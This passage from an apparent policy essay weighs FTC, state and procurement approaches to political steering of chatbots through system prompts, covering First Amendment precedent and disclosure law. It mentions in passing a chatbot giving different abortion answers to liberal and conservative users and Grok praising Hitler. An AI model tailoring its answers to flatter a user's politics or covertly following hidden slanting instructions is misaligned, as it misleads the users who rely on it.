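The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives, but the Court said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Critics of the FTC argue that choosing how a chatbot answers is the same kind of editing.

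*Moody* didn't settle the question for AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a person with First Amendment rights is really making the choice when a company leaves it to a language model. On this reasoning, an owner who writes a political instruction into a system prompt has a better claim to protection than one whose chatbot picked up a slant by accident, because the instruction is a person's deliberate choice. Stronger evidence of steering therefore also makes the chatbot's output look more like an editorial, which the First Amendment protects.

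Legal protection for an opinion doesn't cover fraud in selling it. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that this doesn't help the FTC, because the agency can't police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. In 2004 the FTC refused to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because it would have had to judge the news. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised "scholarly impartiality" and freedom from political prejudice in much stronger terms than any AI company uses today, but the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia for bias.

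Their argument works for slogans like "fair", "balanced" and "truth-seeking", but not for a claim about what the company did. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), one of the cases they discuss, the FTC sued the publisher of a book on diabetes. The court declined to judge the book's medical theories but found two misrepresentations in the advertising that the FTC could pursue. A chatbot owner who advertised "no political instructions" while using some would be in a similar position, and the court wouldn't have to evaluate any political answers.

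An owner can escape this narrower rule by promising nothing, or by making promises too vague to be false. The FTC's broad theory would still cover such an owner, because it treats the nature of the product as an implied promise. Moriarty notes that the agency rejected a similar argument in *International Harvester*, an old case about tractors. Its staff had argued that selling a machine implies that it is reasonably safe, and the commissioners feared that this reasoning would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits".

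#### A standard that changes with the government

A rule against "ideological" distortion gives power to whoever decides what counts as ideology. In a joint comment, EFF and its partners ask readers to imagine a later commission using the same policy against a chatbot's treatment of climate science, vaccines or American history. A conservative owner would then face the demands that the FTC now makes of liberal owners.

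The policy could also work without a lawsuit. Jindia and colleagues call this "jawboning", when officials use threats to get private companies to do what the officials couldn't lawfully order. A small company that can't afford an investigation might remove whatever it thinks the administration dislikes. An auditor would then find that the chatbot had moved right on race or gender and that the owner had instructed it to, even though the owner did so because of government pressure.

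Supporters of a neutral rule can reply that the fault lies in the FTC's examples, not in consumer law. A rule against false claims about a chatbot's instructions applies equally to a company that secretly favors Republicans and one that secretly favors Democrats. That answers the objection to the wording, but officials can still choose which companies to pursue. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson opposed referring a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, partly on First Amendment grounds. The complaint isn't public, but several states have accused the company of falsely presenting that chatbot as safe for children. If the FTC's complaint made a similar accusation, Ferguson seems to have given the speech objection more weight in that case than in this one.

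Clear evidence limits selective enforcement a little. If independent auditors run the same tests on every chatbot and publish the results, an agency that ignores the company with the worst result and pursues one with a milder result has to explain why. But an audit can't force the agency to bring a case.

#### Can the government require disclosure instead?

The critics disagree about whether a law could make companies publish their system prompts. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, allows the government to require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information." EFF and its partners think a law on system prompts might meet that standard because the text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to write anything new or admit to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favored some degree of openness about these prompts. They consider the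 FTC's disclaimer different because it would require a company to describe its own values as opposed to accuracy.

Free Press also wants more transparency, but its lawyers argue in the same public comments that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to how platforms moderate content. They compare required disclosures to making a publication explain its editorial policies, which they say would plainly violate the First Amendment. On that view, a law requiring companies to disclose system prompts looks vulnerable too. It would be like Congress ordering *The New York Times* to publish the memos its editors send to reporters, which a court would almost certainly not allow.

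A system prompt is in part like an editor's memo to a newsroom. Unlike a newsroom memo, it is also a working part of a product that people buy and use for medical questions, tax returns and homework. Courts would have to decide whether to treat it more like an editor's memo or part of a product. A law that required owners to disclose the exact text of the prompt, but not to explain or defend it, would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

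### Missouri's letters

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, used consumer law to challenge chatbot answers he disliked. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to order the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might break the state's law against deceptive business practices, and demanded internal records on how the companies designed their chatbots to produce them.

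The letters have most of the defects that critics see in the FTC's theory. No company had promised that its chatbot would rank presidents correctly on antisemitism, and no correct ranking exists. Microsoft came under suspicion over its chatbot's ranking, although Copilot had reportedly refused to give one. xAI got no letter, although Grok praised Hitler that same month.

The exercise was just as poor an audit. It used one question, with no repeat runs and no earlier answers for comparison, so at most it could reveal a leaning, not steering. Bailey's demand for records could have turned up evidence of steering. But if an official can demand a company's internal files whenever its chatbot criticizes a politician, companies will become more careful about such criticism, even if he finds nothing.

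### The government as a customer

The government has more freedom to set political conditions when it buys a chatbot than when it regulates one. An agency that needs help drafting benefit letters, for example, can decline to buy a chatbot that argues with the recipients. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. EFF and its partners, who call the FTC's proposal unconstitutional, accept that this order may well be lawful for models the government buys.

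The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. It gives critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as examples of what the government objects to, but none from the right. Its exception for political judgments that users request or can readily see is more even-handed. Vendors can qualify for that exception by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its test results or similar documents.

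Disclosing the system prompt is therefore one option among several, and the December 2025 guidance didn't make it compulsory. Every language model vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may request system-level prompts but don't have to, so a company can win a federal contract without showing anyone its political instructions.

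Even when an agency asks, the public may learn nothing, because the vendor gives its answer to the agency. The prompt may also differ from the one in the consumer app, so an owner could sell the government a neutral assistant and keep a slanted one for everybody else. A federal inspection of the government's version would reveal nothing about the public one.

The government's buying power can still affect the public's chatbots through training. Rather than pay to train a separate model for federal customers, a company might train its main model to satisfy the order, which would change the chatbot for ordinary users too. The Supreme Court has limited the government's power to use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for. It is unclear whether that doctrine would help here, since the company would have made the change voluntarily and for money.

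A better version of the order would drop the list of bad ideas and require vendors to give agencies the full system prompt and notify them whenever its political instructions change. That is an ordinary condition for a buyer to set. The order could also require vendors to publish the prompt for the consumer version, but that would reach beyond the product the agencies are buying and would probably end up in court.

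### An open editorial line

Many newspapers have a known political line, and some endorse candidates. Readers allow for this or buy a different paper. A chatbot company could likewise state briefly on the first screen that its assistant favors free markets or stronger unions. Steering would then be lawful and visible, and nobody in government would have to approve the opinion.

To criticize the FTC's plan, EFF and its partners imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with a hidden ideology must change its editing or carry a permanent warning. Almost everyone would call that censorship. Techdirt adds that Breitbart promises to report "accurately and fairly" and Newsmax claims to deliver "real news", so such a rule would threaten conservative outlets as much as liberal ones.

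The comparison doesn't give publishers complete immunity, though. Szóka and colleagues acknowledge that a newspaper has to obey the laws on business practices like any other company, and that the FTC could act if it printed paid advertisements as news. They accept that the same applies to a chatbot that recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. An owner who secretly told a chatbot to praise the cars made by another of his companies would therefore have a much weaker legal defense than one who told it to distrust the media.

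A newspaper is also easier to check than a chatbot. Every reader of a printed edition gets the same editorial, and critics can buy a copy. A chatbot answers in private and may give liberals and conservatives different answers, as GPT-5.5 did on abortion. Its owner can change its political line overnight without publishing the change. People also know that an editorial is meant to persuade them, but they may not expect persuasion when they ask a chatbot about rent caps while planning a household budget.

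A chatbot's answers can also differ from its owner's declared editorial line. Gab presents itself as a right-wing network, yet its chatbot Arya leaned left in the Washington Post's test. A user who corrected for a conservative slant would often have corrected in the wrong direction. Outside auditors therefore still need to test chatbots whose owners declare a line, but the tests are simpler because auditors can compare the answers with that line and don't have to define neutrality.

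#### Can competition do the job?

If users dislike one chatbot's politics, they can try another, often for free. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that market forces discipline companies whose chatbots repeatedly give false or unreliable answers. The FTC's own 1983 statement gives this view some support. The agency is supposed to look hard at whether a case is necessary when a product is cheap, easy to judge and bought often. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit that description, but admits that some answers are much harder to evaluate than others.

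Political steering is among the hardest things for a customer to judge. When a chatbot gets a recipe wrong, the cake fails and the user notices. Someone who reads a slanted paragraph about rent caps gets no such signal, and if a second chatbot answers differently, the reader still can't tell which owner interfered. Owners therefore lose customers to competitors over steering only after somebody has exposed it.

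Some evidence suggests that exposure works. xAI withdrew the February line and the May edit within about a day of users noticing them, without an order from a regulator. Customers may also reward balance, since the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers found a preference for neutral answers. But an answer that seems neutral can still leave out what the owner wants hidden, as happened with the February line.

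The pressure also fades. In July 2025, xAI withdrew the instruction that allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims, then restored it about a week later. When the company stopped updating its published prompts at the end of that year, neither its customers nor the FTC made it resume.
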